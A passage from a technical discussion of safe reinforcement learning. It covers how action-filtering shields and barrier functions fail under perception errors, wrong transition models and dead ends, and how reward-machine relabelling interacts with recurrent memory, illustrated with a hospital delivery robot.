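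The guarantee now holds only with some probability, and the chance of an error grows with each step. If each set contains the true state with probability 0.99 and errors are independent, all 40 sets on a 40-step route are correct only 67 percent of the time. Most of these errors would be harmless, because few steps are close to the ward. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) also allows for detector errors. It assumes an exact model of how the environment changes and estimates the errors from limited labelled examples. With either method, a new kind of trolley could make errors more frequent than they were in the labelled examples.

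The shield can also fail if its model omits a transition. Suppose the robot in the model moves at most one cell at a time, but the real robot sometimes slides two on a wet floor. The shield lets a contaminated robot approach the ward door, and it slides into the ward. A barrier function can fail in the same way if its equation of motion is wrong.

If a shield only has to prevent violations, its model can safely include transitions that never happen, because they only make the shield more cautious. But Carr and colleagues require the model's transitions to be exactly right if the shield must also keep the goal reachable. For example, if the model includes a lift that is out of service, the shield may let the robot into a wing from which it cannot reach the ward.

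A learner can build or correct the model from experience. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler et al., 2022) learns an automaton that models a random environment and computes shields from it. The paper also describes earlier work that updates transition probabilities and recomputes the shield at regular intervals. However, a learner that hasn't been told the robot can slide may discover this only when the robot slides into the ward.

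Finally, the filter may leave no permitted action. Suppose a contaminated robot enters an airlock whose outer door locks behind it. The only other exit leads to the ward, and a fire rule forbids waiting in the airlock. A shield that checks only the next step detects the problem only after the robot is inside. The shields in the grid games avoid such traps by keeping the agent out of states from which it cannot reach the goal.

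Even these shields cannot make the agent reach the goal quickly. The guarantee of eventual success assumes that the policy keeps trying every permitted action, and it has no time limit. In the chase game, random play reached the exit in about 1 percent of episodes without a shield and 8 percent with one. In very short episodes of a refuelling game, an unshielded agent sometimes did better because it risked running out of fuel.

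A barrier filter always has a permitted command if the obstacles stand still and the robot can stop, because stopping leaves b unchanged. But if a porter pushes a trolley towards the robot in a dead-end corridor, every available command may reduce b too much. The designer then needs a fallback, such as stopping and sounding an alarm, which the guarantee does not cover.

### Does the automaton still save data?

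The automaton state records whether the robot is clean, so the network doesn't have to learn to track this, though it may still need to remember other things. Counterfactual experience, which recomputes each real step for every automaton state, is harder to combine with learned memory because each stored step also contains the hidden states h and h′. Relabelling changes the automaton states u and u′ and the reward, but the hidden states still come from the real history. A relabelled step may therefore pair the automaton state "clean" with the hidden state of a robot that has never visited the station.

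Such a pair can never occur, but the example is still correct if o and h predict the next observation and events as well as the full history does. In that case, as in ordinary CRM, the automaton state in the example doesn't affect what happens next in the building.

Training does not ensure that h meets this condition. Because the network also receives u, storing in h what it can infer from u does little to improve its performance. Suppose a gate on the way to the ward starts closed and opens permanently when the robot uses the station. The robot can find out whether the gate is open only by pushing it. The gate is always open when the robot is clean, so the network can predict this from u and leave the gate's state out of h.

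When a contaminated robot that has not yet visited the station pushes against the closed gate, relabelling the step creates an example in which a clean robot pushes and the gate stays shut. If the training data contain nine such examples for every real push by a clean robot, the network learns that the gate is open for clean robots only 10 percent of the time, even though contamination does not affect the gate. The error arises because visiting the station both opens the gate and changes the automaton state, while the hidden state records neither change.

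Toro Icarte and colleagues point out a similar failure in their example of the hidden force and the button. Even with a correct machine, their method would train the "force off" state on steps taken while the force was on, because the same events are possible in both states.

Two design choices should reduce the problem, although this follows from the condition above and not from published experiments. The first is to train the recurrent layer, without u as an input, to predict the next observation and events, so that training favours storing the gate's position. The second is to supply u only to the layers after the recurrent one. If the recurrent layer received u, each relabelled example would need new hidden states, and computing them would require inventing an earlier history that led to ū.

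When the condition holds, relabelling could also help train the learned memory. A contaminated robot gets a reward of 0 for entering the ward, which does little to train the network to remember where the ward is. In the relabelled example, the robot is clean and gets a reward of 1. An off-policy learner can use this example to train the network to store the ward's position before the robot's first successful delivery. How much data this would save is an open question.

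The automaton can also help by rewarding progress, if the policy must remember the right information to earn the rewards, as in the hidden-path task described earlier. Rewarding the hospital robot for decontamination could train it to remember where the station is, but not where it saw the trolleys.

Rewards for progress can conflict with exploration bonuses. On the hidden path, *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* found that adding the E3B bonus to the progress reward lowered RetNet's success rate from 75 to 61 percent and the GRU's from 31 to 18 percent. A designer who adds rewards for automaton progress may therefore need to reduce or remove the exploration bonus.
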